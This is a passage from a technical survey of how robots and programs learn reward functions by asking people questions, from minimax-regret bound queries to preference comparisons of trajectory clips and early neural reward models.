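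To keep the arithmetic simple, the robot in this example can't choose at random, but Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that do. If the robot tossed a coin to choose between a and b, its maximum regret before asking any questions would be 3, because in either worst case it would pick the wrong action only half the time.

Most earlier work on tasks with uncertain numbers used maximin, which picks the policy with the highest guaranteed total reward. This can be too cautious. If a is worth between 0 and 10 and b is worth exactly 1, maximin picks b, which guarantees 1 but may give up 9. Minimax regret picks a, which gives up at most 1.

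### Finding the worst case

Calculating minimax regret is much harder in sequential tasks. Ten states and five actions allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 policies, even without counting random ones. The usual method of working backwards one step at a time doesn't work here, because it could assume a reward of 0 the first time the robot visits a state-action pair and 10 the second, although no single reward function allows both.

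Regan and Boutilier therefore adapted the growing list of rivals that Boutilier's group had used for product configurations. Each entry is now a reward function and the best policy for it. The program adds entries by searching for the reward function under which its current policy falls furthest short of the best one. They describe this as a game against an imaginary adversary, so they call the last reward function found the adversarial reward and its best policy the adversarial policy.

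This search takes most of the computing time because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. The exact version was practical only for small tasks. Allowing those variables to take fractional values made the search much faster, and the resulting minimax regret was off by well under 10 per cent on average. However, the approximation can understate the minimax regret but never overstate it, so a program that relies on it may stop asking questions before its guarantee holds.

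### Choosing the next question

Regan and Boutilier adapted two rules from the product interviews. The simple rule still halves the widest gap. The selective rule, which they call the current solution strategy, now multiplies each gap by a visit count before comparing them. It uses the current policy's count or the adversarial policy's count, whichever is larger:

score(s, a) = max{ f(s, a), g(s, a) } × gap(s, a)

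In the example above, both rules select a for the first question, because it has the wider gap and each action is one that the current policy or the adversarial policy would take. Now add an action c, worth between −30 and 3, which can never be the best action because b is worth at least 4. The simple rule selects c first, because its gap of 33 is the widest, but the answer leaves the minimax regret at 6. Neither policy would take c, so the current solution strategy gives it a score of zero and selects a.

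In a longer task, a reward can be relevant but matter only a little. Suppose the coffee robot's reward for crossing the laptop has a gap of 100, but both policies would rarely cross it, giving a visit count of 0.05. The reward for waiting at the doorway has a gap of only 20, but one of the policies has a visit count of 3 there. Multiplying each gap by its visit count gives scores of 5 for the laptop and 60 for the doorway, so the robot asks about the doorway.

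### How many rewards the questions left alone

For their main experiment, Regan and Boutilier generated 20 random tasks, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 rewards. They drew the true rewards at random and then set random limits around them. With the current solution strategy, the policy was close to the best one after fewer than 50 questions on average, less than one per reward. Proving that the policy was the best possible took more questions, but still fewer than 100. Much of the questioning therefore went into the proof, which is hard to skip in practice because nobody can tell that the policy is already good without knowing the true reward.

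The program found a provably best policy without knowing the rewards precisely. When the questions ended, 67.8 per cent of the total length of the reward intervals was still unresolved. The program had asked no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. The simple rule reduced the unresolved length to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly, because it gathered more information about the owner's rewards overall but less of what was needed to choose a policy.

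They also ran both rules with maximin policies in place of regret-based ones. The regret-based program with the current solution strategy had much lower regret. Surprisingly, after the first few questions it also achieved higher guaranteed totals than the maximin programs, even though maximin policies are chosen to maximize the guaranteed total. Its questions reduced the uncertainty about the rewards that mattered most.

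The saving was larger in the computing-resource task. A manager program repeatedly divides three units of resource between two servers as demand for each changes. The reward is how useful the resources are to the servers, minus a penalty for taking resources away from one of them. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four of the 900 state-action pairs. On average the questions covered 106.5 pairs, about 12 per cent, whereas questions based on maximin covered just over 68 per cent. Narrowing all 900 rewards to one of eight levels would have taken 2,700 questions.

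In both experiments, the users were simulated by a program that looked up the true reward and always reported correctly whether it was above or below the number in the question. A single wrong answer would rule out the true reward function, so the guarantee would no longer cover it. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. Perfect answers are a more reasonable assumption in the computing-resource task, where servers would calculate the answers. Each calculation takes a lot of optimisation and simulation, so the number of questions matters there too. For people, the counts of 100 and 200 are best read as what the method needs when every answer is correct.

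The guarantee also applies only to the task as the engineer described it. If the owner moves the desk, the robot may pass through states it previously had no reason to enter, and rewards it never asked about may start to matter. Skipping those questions makes sense when the aim is a good policy for one task. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for a machine that learns by asking an expert to demonstrate from a chosen starting state. Such a machine can find a good policy without learning the exact rewards of states it already knows to avoid, but it may need to ask about those states if researchers want the reward itself, for example to understand an animal's behaviour.

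### Making the calculation fast enough for an interview

The program also has to recalculate minimax regret between questions quickly enough to keep the interview moving. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor showed in 2009 that this calculation is NP-hard, as Oh and Kim (2012) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, so no known method is fast on every large task. Much of the later work tried to do the heavy computation before the interview.

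Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, made use of the fact that most policies are never the best, whatever the reward. They call a policy nondominated if at least one of the possible reward functions makes it the best. Suppose the coffee robot's only unknown is the penalty x for passing near the laptop, somewhere between 0 and 10, and it has four routes:

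| Route | Expected return | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 − x | x is below 3.3 |
| Squeeze past | 8 − 0.4x | x is between 3.3 and 7.5 |
| Long detour | 5 | x is above 7.5 |
| Straight across, but slowly | 9 − x | Never |

The worst rival to any policy is the best policy for some reward function, so the slow crossing can't be the worst rival and the program can leave it out. With a complete list of nondominated policies, the program can replace the slow search for the worst case with one small, quick calculation for each policy on the list. In tests on tasks with three to seven states, this took roughly a tenth of the time of the 2009 method, not counting the time to make the list.

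Making the list can take very long. Its length depends much more on how many separate numbers make up the reward than on how many states there are. With a reward built from two yes-or-no attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. Adding reward numbers to a task with 64 states had a much larger effect:

| Separate numbers in the reward | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to list them |
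|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often good enough. In tasks with 256 states and six reward numbers, the first 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. The program found those 500 in under two hours, before any interview would begin, and could then calculate minimax regret in less than 0.4 seconds on average. Regan and Boutilier also proved that if the best listed policy is never more than ε worse than the true best, whatever the reward, then the maximum regret of the policy chosen from the list is at most 2ε above the smallest possible. But their 2010 algorithm could not determine how large ε was.

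Oh and Kim found a faster way to make the list. Each nondominated policy is the best one throughout some region of the space of reward functions. For example, squeezing past is best for penalties from 3.3 to 7.5. These regions fit together without gaps, so the algorithm can start in one, find its boundaries, and cross each boundary to reach a neighbouring policy, continuing until it has found them all. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the 2010 algorithm's running time grows faster. Oh and Kim report that their algorithm was faster by orders of magnitude.

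Additive rewards make the computation easier and reduce the number of questions needed. The computing-resource task has 900 state-action pairs, but the unknown part of its reward is the sum of two servers' utilities. Each utility depends only on that server's demand, which has three levels, and its share of the resources, from zero to three units. That makes 24 unknown numbers, and placing each in one of eight levels would take 72 questions, instead of 2,700 for 900 separate rewards. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Regan and Boutilier developed rules for choosing questions about additive rewards, and exact and approximate ways to calculate minimax regret. They tested these on computing-resource and assistive-technology tasks.

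An assistive task also shows how slow computing can lengthen an interview. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier used a simplified model of a system that guides a person with dementia through an everyday task such as handwashing. At each step the system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The reward combines benefits for finishing the task and making progress with penalties for delay and prompting. The model has 3,012 state-action pairs but only 12 reward numbers, which the system would have to learn from a caregiver.

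Regan and Boutilier limited the list of nondominated policies so that each minimax regret calculation took at most one second, which left room for less than 5 per cent of the policies. When the list stayed the same throughout the interview, the guarantee stopped improving after about 40 questions, at roughly 18 per cent of the initial regret. The program has to add the list's error to the regret it calculates, and further answers could not remove that error.

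They solved this by updating the list during the interview. If the coffee robot learns that the penalty x is below 5, the long detour can no longer be the best route, so the program can replace it with another policy. A new algorithm chose which policies to add and supplied the missing value of ε. They assumed the caregiver would take about ten seconds to answer each question, and the program used this time to update the list. With these updates, the program found the best policy in about 60 questions. It needed about 12 to bring the regret limit down to 20 per cent of its initial level, compared with almost 35 when the list was fixed.

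Sixty questions for 12 numbers is five per number, whereas the random tasks of 2009 needed fewer than two. This is probably partly because the additive structure had already reduced the unknown rewards to 12 numbers. Each number affects many state-action pairs, so the program can safely ignore few of the numbers.

### Comparing bags of rewards

To answer a bound query, a person needs a sense of how much 50 is, unless the query uses a gamble in place of the number. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, replaced bound queries with comparisons. Their program starts with the order of the rewards, but not how far apart they are. It begins computing the best policy immediately and issues a query only when it can't continue without the answer. Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial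 in the size of the task.

Value iteration is a standard way of finding the best policy. The program starts by valuing every state at zero. For each state, it calculates the value of every action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states that may follow, and keeps the highest. It repeats this until the values stop changing. When the rewards are unknown, Weng and Zanuttini's version keeps a bag of rewards, which is a count of each kind of reward, instead of a total, and it has to choose between two bags to decide which action is better.

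Suppose deliveries by the coffee robot can end in three ways. To fix the scale, a spill is worth 0 and an on-time delivery is worth 1. A late delivery is worth some unknown amount x in between. In one state, the fast route has an even chance of a spill or an on-time delivery, while the slow route is certain to be late. The program asks the owner whether one spill and one on-time delivery are as good as two late deliveries. The owner prefers the late deliveries, so x is at least 0.5. In another state, the fast route has a 60 per cent chance of a spill, so it is worth 0.4, which is less than a late delivery, and the program chooses the slow route without asking.

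The original version asked a question as soon as it reached two bags that it could not compare. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015) made three changes in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*. Their program waits to ask questions until it has evaluated every action, because a third action may be better than both of the ones it could not compare. It then asks the most useful question first, which it can find, for example, by drawing 5,000 reward functions from those still possible and choosing the question that comes closest to splitting them in half. It also accepts a small risk of choosing the wrong bag in the early rounds, when the values are still rough, and the risk it allows shrinks to almost nothing as the rounds continue.

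Gilbert and colleagues tested the changes on the two tasks that Regan and Boutilier had used, with simulated users and averages over 20 runs:

| Version | Questions in the computing-resource task | Questions in the dementia-assistance task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| With delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| Also asking the most useful question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| Also allowing small early errors | 66.3 | 71.2 |

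In random tasks with 300 states and ten kinds of reward, the changes together cut the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. The number of questions rose slowly with the number of states and much faster with the number of kinds of reward. The number of nondominated policies followed the same pattern. In a preliminary test on tasks with 50 states, delaying questions over three rounds of value iteration lowered the number of questions to about 25, but the number of bags to track can become unmanageably large.

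The 66 questions here are not directly comparable with the 200 that Regan and Boutilier needed for the computing-resource task, because the two programs started with different information. Interactive value iteration is given the order of the rewards, and putting ten rewards in order can itself take 22 or more comparisons. The rewards in the two experiments also came from different random draws. On the dementia task, where the additive model needed about 60 bound queries, the comparisons show no advantage.

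Gilbert and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to compare outcomes than to put numbers on rewards. This is true when comparing one spill and one on-time delivery with two late deliveries. But after a few rounds the bags contain expected, discounted counts, so the owner might have to compare 0.7 spills and 2.3 on-time deliveries with 3.1 late ones. Neither the original abstract problem nor the simulated tests show whether people could answer such questions reliably.

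### Asking about actions and plans

The owner who said yes to standing beside the desk had the right action in mind but gave the wrong number, so a machine could ask about the action instead. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compared bound queries with advice about the best action in a given state. Such advice concerns long-term value, so the program uses it to limit the values of the actions and then works out which rewards are compatible with those limits.

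They also tried a richer form of advice, in which users also say what outcome they hope for. In one example, a driver wants a navigation device to take road Y because it has a view of a canyon, which rain might hide. If the driver says only "take Y", the device may switch back to the shorter road X at the first opportunity. If the driver also mentions the canyon, the device can stay on Y until the view and then switch.

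In random tasks with 20 to 50 states, bound queries lowered maximum regret well, but advice did not. When Benavent and Zanuttini instead measured regret under the simulated user's true reward, advice quickly led to better policies than bound queries did. Guarding against every possible reward function can therefore require questions that this particular user did not need to answer. Advice also worked better when users corrected the program's plan one action at a time and saw the new plan after each correction. Fewer than ten pieces of advice given this way achieved more than an average of 17 given all at once. Letting users say what they hoped for made little difference in these conversations but helped a lot when they had to give all their advice together.

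A machine can also ask a person to choose between entire policies. Regan and Boutilier suggested this in 2009 because such a choice concerns total value, which the person then can't confuse with immediate reward. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, studied a robot that may ask only one multiple-choice question. The robot has a list of candidate reward functions with a probability for each, and it assumes that the person answers correctly. Adapting an earlier result, they showed that the best question asking the person to choose among k policies is at least as useful to the robot as any other question with k possible answers.

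There are too many sets of policies to check them all, so the program builds the question one option at a time. It starts with the policy that is best on average, then keeps adding whichever policy would improve most on the options already chosen. With two options, the question is guaranteed to achieve at least 75 per cent of the expected value of the best possible question. The guarantee falls as options are added, but never below 63 per cent.

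A complete policy specifies an action for every state, which is too much for most people to judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the robot ask an easier question about short trajectories that start from the same state. The robot looks for the set of trajectories for which the person's answer would best predict their answer to the policy question. In their simulations, this could beat earlier ways of choosing trajectories, particularly when the person had only a few to compare.

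## Robots that choose which behaviours to compare, from 2011 to 2020

A person can watch a robot make two deliveries and say which was better, even if they can't say whether carrying a full mug over the laptop is worth a reward of 50. From 2011, researchers built robots that learn from such comparisons of whole trajectories or short clips, instead of from bounds on single rewards. The robot chooses which behaviours to show, and much of the research was about how to choose them well.

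The idea came partly from swarm robotics, where engineers can describe what they want from a swarm but not what each robot should do. They cannot write a reward for one robot or demonstrate its part, but they can tell a better attempt from a worse one. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag therefore had the robot show a behaviour and an expert rank it against those shown before. A program then fitted a score that reproduced the ranking. The robot tried out many new policies by itself and picked the next one to show, favouring policies that scored high or differed from everything the expert had seen.

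In one simulated test, a robot with eight infrared sensors had to cross a maze. A program acted as the expert, preferring whichever run came closer to the exit or reached it sooner. On average, the robot reached the exit after showing the expert 39 behaviours. A version without the learned score, which showed the expert every candidate, needed 140. The expert ranked each behaviour among all the earlier ones, so it gave more information than 39 yes/no answers would. A complete ranking of 39 behaviours can carry up to 154 bits.

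A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, reduced each question to one comparison, between a new behaviour and the best one so far. They consider every set of weights w that fits the answers. A candidate trajectory τ, with feature totals φ(τ), then scores the average value of whichever of the two the expert would choose:

score(τ) = average over w of max{ w·φ(τ), w·φ(best so far) }

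A candidate can score well even if it is probably worse than the current best, as long as it might be much better. As in the decision analysts' interviews, the aim is to make a good choice, and an accurate reward matters only as far as it helps with that.

Akrour and colleagues tested an approximation of this rule on two simulated tasks. In one, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. In the other, a program sets a cancer patient's drug doses over 12 months to keep both tumour size and toxicity low. A rival method that started from an expert's demonstration found the best policy in the second round on the cancer task and after seven rounds on average on the car task. APRIL, which had no demonstration, matched it after about 15 comparisons on both tasks, but a simulated expert made those comparisons.

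These experts had to judge whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), showed experts pairs of much shorter clips, usually only ten steps long. Both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the expert says which looks more like the behaviour they have in mind. The program keeps a probability for each possible policy but does not estimate rewards. It can therefore learn how to do a task, but it has no reward it could use to make a new plan if the task changes.

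Under the more careful of their two rules, the program generates many pairs of clips and asks about the pair whose answer should change the probabilities most. With the weak car, 50 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often showed nearly identical behaviour. Choosing the questions made little difference in two other tasks. A simulated gymnast learned to swing up into a handstand from 25 random questions. In a bicycle-balancing task, Wilson and colleagues started every clip close to balance, where good and bad riding are easy to tell apart, so random questions were informative too.

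### A few weights in place of a whole reward

From 2017, Dorsa Sadigh, Erdem Bıyık and others developed a version of this approach that learns a reward. They used the linear model, w·φ(τ), in which the designer supplies the features and the robot learns only the weights.

Most of their studies use a driving simulator with four features: closeness to the centre of a lane, speed, alignment with the road and closeness to another car. Doubling all four weights leaves every preference the same, so the researchers restrict the length of the weight vector w, which leaves three free numbers to set its direction. Placing each number at one of eight levels takes 3 bits, or 9 bits in total. If one answer in ten is wrong, the minimum is about 17 questions, so tens of questions can be enough. The minimum for the 50 separate rewards of the small coffee task is 283.

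This saving requires the designer to decide in advance what the owner might care about, down to the formulas. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses a speed feature that is the average of (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed in the simulator's units. A negative weight on this feature means the owner likes a speed of 1 and a positive weight means the owner dislikes it, but no weight can express a liking for 1.2. The lane feature is the average of exp(−30d²), where d is the distance from the nearest lane centre. This expression falls from 1 at the centre to 0.07 at a distance of 0.3, and an owner who minds drifting less cannot change the 30.

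### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the linear model to driving, where people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical score. Their program generates both trajectories in each comparison, subject to the car's physics and with other vehicles moving around it, and chooses the pair by a rule called volume removal.

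When the person prefers A, the program applies Bayes' rule and multiplies the probability of each w by P(A | w). Before it rescales the probabilities, their total falls below 1, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Since the program can't know the answer beforehand, it looks for the pair that guarantees the largest loss:

score(A, B) = min{ average of 1 − P(A | w), average of 1 − P(B | w) }

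If the person never made mistakes, this would mean cutting the set of remaining weights in half, as the robot did with the range from 0 to 100. In simulated driving, the method converged on the true reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions or did not create their own trajectories.

Choosing the best question one at a time also comes with a guarantee, which Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) restate in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. If the program asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. With about 2.3 times as many questions, for example, it removes at least 90 per cent as much.

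Volume is a poor measure of learning, however. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a robot can get the highest possible score by showing the same trajectory twice, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer. If p is the average chance, over all w, that the person picks A, the score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most one half. When the two clips are identical, everyone picks A half the time whatever their weights, so p is one half and the score reaches its maximum. The same holds for questions with more than two options.

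Volume removal had worked in earlier experiments because the search for the best pair was imperfect. The score has many local peaks across possible trajectories, and a search program usually stops at one of them. At these peaks, the two clips differ and the answer is informative.

Clips that differ may still be hard to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that knows only that its owner's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether 4.9 is better than 5.1. Asking about 3 and 7 would also split the range at 5, and the owner could see the difference.

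### Questions that a person can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume with information gain, which they also wrote in terms of the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would be even to someone who knew the person's weights. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

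Suppose the coffee robot considers two rewards equally likely, one for an owner in a hurry and one for an owner worried about the laptop. It can ask its owner to compare two clips that either kind of owner would find equally good, or to compare a fast delivery (A) with a careful one (B).

| | Two equally good clips | Fast or careful delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hurried owner picks A | 50% | 90% |
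| Chance that a worried owner picks A | 50% | 10% |
| Robot's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Owner's own uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Volume removal gives the two questions the same score because each removes half the volume. Each reward starts with a probability of 0.5. If the owner picks A from the equally good clips, the program multiplies both probabilities by 0.5 and gets 0.25 and 0.25, so the two rewards are still equally likely. If the owner picks the fast delivery, the program gets 0.45 and 0.05, so the hurried reward is now nine times as likely as the other.

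Two identical clips have an information gain of zero, the lowest possible, so the robot never prefers them to a useful question. Calculating information gain takes about as long as calculating volume removal, since both average over the same samples of w. But the robot judges how easy a question is using only its model of the person, here the Bradley-Terry formula, so it treats a large difference in reward as easy to judge even if the person can't see it on the screen. Later proofs also showed that asking about near-ties can be efficient under certain conditions.

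Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules by simulating 100 users with random weights in each of four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They measured the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learned ones, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Learning was faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers under that rule, especially early on.

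The simulated users did better still when they could answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers under both rules. In the model for this option, a person facing two equally good clips calls them equal 46 per cent of the time. When one clip is better by 3, the chance falls to 10 per cent. In three of the four tasks, the robot learned more when it used the "about equal" answers than when it discarded them.

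They then tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants compared clips from the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve compared movements of a real Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which. After every question, participants rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. The simulation participants then watched the best trajectory under each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

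Each of those rewards came from only 15 answers, so this is good evidence that information gain works better in a short interview. It doesn't establish how many questions either rule takes to reach a given accuracy. Bıyık and colleagues also asked participants to rank the features first so that their answers would be consistent, which an owner at home would be unlikely to do.

### When to stop asking

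A robot that scores questions in bits can also decide when to stop. Like Boutilier, Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), and their robot stops as soon as no question is worth its cost:

stop when max over Q of [ information gain(Q) − c(Q) ] < 0

In one version, a question counts as easy if its two clips differ much more in one feature than in any other, because the person can then see which feature the question is about.

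In the coffee example, suppose the robot keeps offering new pairs of fast and careful deliveries, and stops when it expects to gain less than 0.1 bits from the next question. It expects to gain 0.53 bits from the first question. If the owner picks the fast delivery, it expects to gain 0.21 bits from a second. If the owner picks the fast delivery again, the robot is 98.8 per cent sure that the owner is in a hurry. It would then expect to gain only 0.03 bits from a third question, so it stops.

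This rule looks only one question ahead, which Boutilier had shown can end an interview too soon. This problem does not arise for a fixed list of questions whose value is measured in bits, because the answers together never give more information about the reward than the sum of what each gives alone. If no single question is informative enough to justify asking it, no list of them is either. Bıyık and colleagues used this fact to prove that their rule stops at the best time.

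Their proof assumes that the later questions are fixed, but a robot can change its plan after each answer. Suppose each question costs 0.25 bits. The rule then stops after the first answer, because a second question would gain only 0.21 bits. If the robot instead asked a second question, and a third only when the second answer contradicted the first, it would gain 0.307 bits on average at an average cost of 0.295. The rule therefore stops too soon here, but the average loss is only 0.012 bits. In their simulations, the rule stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest.

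Setting the cost is harder, since someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 simulated users to choose a cost that would end questioning roughly when the learned weights stopped improving, then tested it on 100 others. A designer without simulated users would have to guess. The rule also counts every bit equally, whether or not it would change what the robot does. Later methods addressed this by choosing questions for their effect on behaviour.

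### Saving time and questions

A robot can take longer to compose a good question than a person takes to answer it. In five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh found that the original method took between 79 and 189 seconds to produce each question. The driving task took 79 seconds per question, so asking 70 questions would mean about an hour and a half of waiting. By preparing questions in batches of ten, they cut the time to between four and six seconds per question.

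The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near copies of one another, so most of the answers add little new information. The most effective of the four methods tested starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions from a pool of half a million random ones. It finds the two most similar questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

Batches save time but take more questions, because the robot can't use the first answer when it chooses the second question. In the worst case, where only one question in each batch of ten is useful, guaranteeing 90 per cent of the best volume takes 23 times as many questions, rather than 2.3 times as many. In practice the loss was much smaller. On an abstract test problem, batches did worse than single questions but better than random ones. In the tossing task and a moon-landing task, batches did better than single questions,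 probably because the search for single questions got stuck on poor ones.

Part of the speed came from preparing the pool in advance, which a program can also do when it asks one question at a time, as in Bıyık and colleagues' 2019 simulations. With batches, though, the program doesn't have to update its probabilities after every answer, and several people can answer at once when the aim is to learn what a group wants.

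Ten people then answered 150 questions each in the driving and tossing tasks. Seventy questions were enough for safe and sensible driving in a test where the program controlled only the steering, at a fixed speed. Tossing took about 100. Both counts are several times the theoretical minimum of 17 for three free numbers, and much closer to the number an owner might have to answer.

Most of the drivers ended up with very similar weights, but two differed. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other mistook some of the collisions for near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. The second driver's weights partly reflect this misreading of the clips, which the robot could not distinguish from a real willingness to take risks.

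A robot can also ask fewer questions by getting more information from each one, for example by asking for a ranking. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) models a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best clip, then the best of the rest, and so on. In simulated driving and moon landing, the robot learned as much when people ranked three clips as when they picked the best of five. This is consistent with the information each answer can provide, since three clips have six possible orders, worth up to 2.6 bits, while a choice among five is worth up to 2.3. The person ranking three clips has two fewer to watch but must also decide which of the losing clips is better.

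Their main proposal was to begin with a demonstration. Comparisons spend many questions finding roughly the right region of weights, and even a clumsy demonstration can point to that region at once. The program treats the demonstration as evidence in the usual way, with

P(w | demonstration) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(demonstration))

where β is how skilful it assumes the person to be. In simulation, ten questions after one demonstration achieved as much as 30 questions alone in driving, 35 in moon landing and 20 in reaching with a robot arm.

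More demonstrations did not always help. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting from three was worse than starting from one, though still better than starting from none. Poor demonstrations make the program confident in the wrong region, and it then needs extra questions to correct the mistake. Palan and colleagues reduced this problem by including the demonstration as an option in the first question and carrying the winner of each question into the next. With a poor demonstration in the driving task, ten such questions worked better than 25 ordinary ones.

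Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot to reach for a target while keeping its arm low and clear of an obstacle. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 questions. They gave the demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. Participants judged that the robot did the task better when trained with questions, and they preferred that system, but they didn't find it any easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to appear, which adds up to about 11 minutes of waiting, and one participant found it hard to tell what the questions were about. The study didn't include a robot trained by questions alone, so the evidence that a demonstration reduces the number of questions needed comes from the simulations.

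### Curved rewards and missing features

No weighted sum of the four driving features can represent the driver who likes a speed of 1.2. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues removed this restriction in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) by letting the reward be any smooth function of the features. In their example, a robot plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance from the ball to each target, while a nonlinear reward needs only the speed and angle of the shot.

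A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such functions, in which trajectories with similar features probably have similar rewards. In its basic form, the correlation between the rewards of two trajectories is exp(−θ × distance²), where distance is measured between their lists of features. If θ is 1, the correlation is 0.78 for two shots that are 0.5 apart and 0.02 for two that are 2 apart. A comparison therefore reveals a lot about similar shots and almost nothing about distant ones. In a linear model, by contrast, every answer helps to estimate weights that apply to all trajectories.

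This makes the choice of questions more important. Bıyık and colleagues derived an information-gain formula for Gaussian processes, which again gives two identical clips a score of zero. In simulated driving and tossing, questions selected with the formula taught the robot faster than random ones. The designers could also supply plain speed as a feature without deciding beforehand which speed was best. They still had to keep the list of features short, because a long one would require too much computation.

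A curved reward does not help when the list of features omits something the owner cares about. Suppose the coffee robot's features are speed and distance to the laptop, but its owner cares only about noise. The wheels are loud when the robot moves fast over floorboards, but silent on carpet. If every clip shows floorboards, the owner always picks the clip in which the robot moves more slowly, and the robot learns that slowness is good. It will then move slowly on carpet too, where its speed doesn't bother the owner. Further questions about floorboards only make it more certain. If the clips show both kinds of floor, the owner's choices on carpet look random, and the robot learns a weaker penalty for speed, which is too small for floorboards and too large for carpet.

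None of the rules for choosing questions can detect the problem, because they all use the same list of features. A person who answers consistently based on noise looks the same as one who answers carelessly based on speed. The stopping rule doesn't account for this either, so it may end the interview once the robot assigns high probability to weights that don't describe the owner's preferences.

Faulty features can also cause problems when the scene differs from the one where the robot learned. In the study with the Fetch robot, learning from demonstrations alone often put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. When Palan and colleagues moved the obstacle closer, some robots trained this way never reached for the target. The researchers expect that better features and more varied training scenes would have prevented this. Robots that also learned from comparisons were affected much less,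 which suggests that learning from comparisons depends less on having good features, though the study did not test this rigorously.

In 2011, Akrour and colleagues had built features from the robot's records instead of picking them by hand. Their program grouped sensor and motor readings into recurring patterns and used the share of time spent in each pattern as a feature. The maze robot had up to 1,000 of these features. A few dozen rankings can't determine that many weights, although they were enough to find a way out of the maze. The features could contain only what the sensors picked up. The infrared sensors gave the same readings everywhere far from a wall, and a robot without a microphone could not have learned about noise. Neural networks can learn their own features from richer observations such as video, but training them took hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

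## Neural reward models trained on hundreds or thousands of comparisons, from 2017

A neural network does not need a designer's list of features. It takes raw readings, such as joint angles or video pixels, passes them through several layers of simple calculations, and outputs a reward. Training fits the weights in every layer to the person's answers, and the quantities computed in the middle layers take the place of the features. If the readings include sound, training can make the reward depend on noise even if nobody mentioned it.

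The drawback is that neural reward models have far more unknowns than the driving rewards of the previous years, which had three free numbers. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models for simulated robots, including a one-legged one called Hopper. Hopper's reward network takes 14 numbers describing its joints, speeds and motors, and has two layers of 64 units, with about 5,200 weights in total. Specifying each weight as one of eight levels would take more than 15,000 bits. The researchers used 700 comparisons, which carry at most about 1,100 bits even when "equally good" counts as a third answer.

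Training still worked because it did not have to find one particular setting of the weights. Many settings give the same reward, and the training program penalises large weights, which favours simple functions. The true rewards in these robot tasks were also simple. Christiano and colleagues note that they are all quadratic functions of the inputs, and a quadratic function of 14 inputs has at most 119 coefficients apart from its constant. Setting each coefficient to one of eight levels takes three bits, or 357 bits in total, so 700 comparisons is plausible for a network that finds the right kind of function by itself.

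### Learning the reward and the behaviour together

The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. A policy network controls the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning program adjusts it towards higher predicted reward.
2. A selection program cuts pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. A training program fits the reward model to the answers collected so far.

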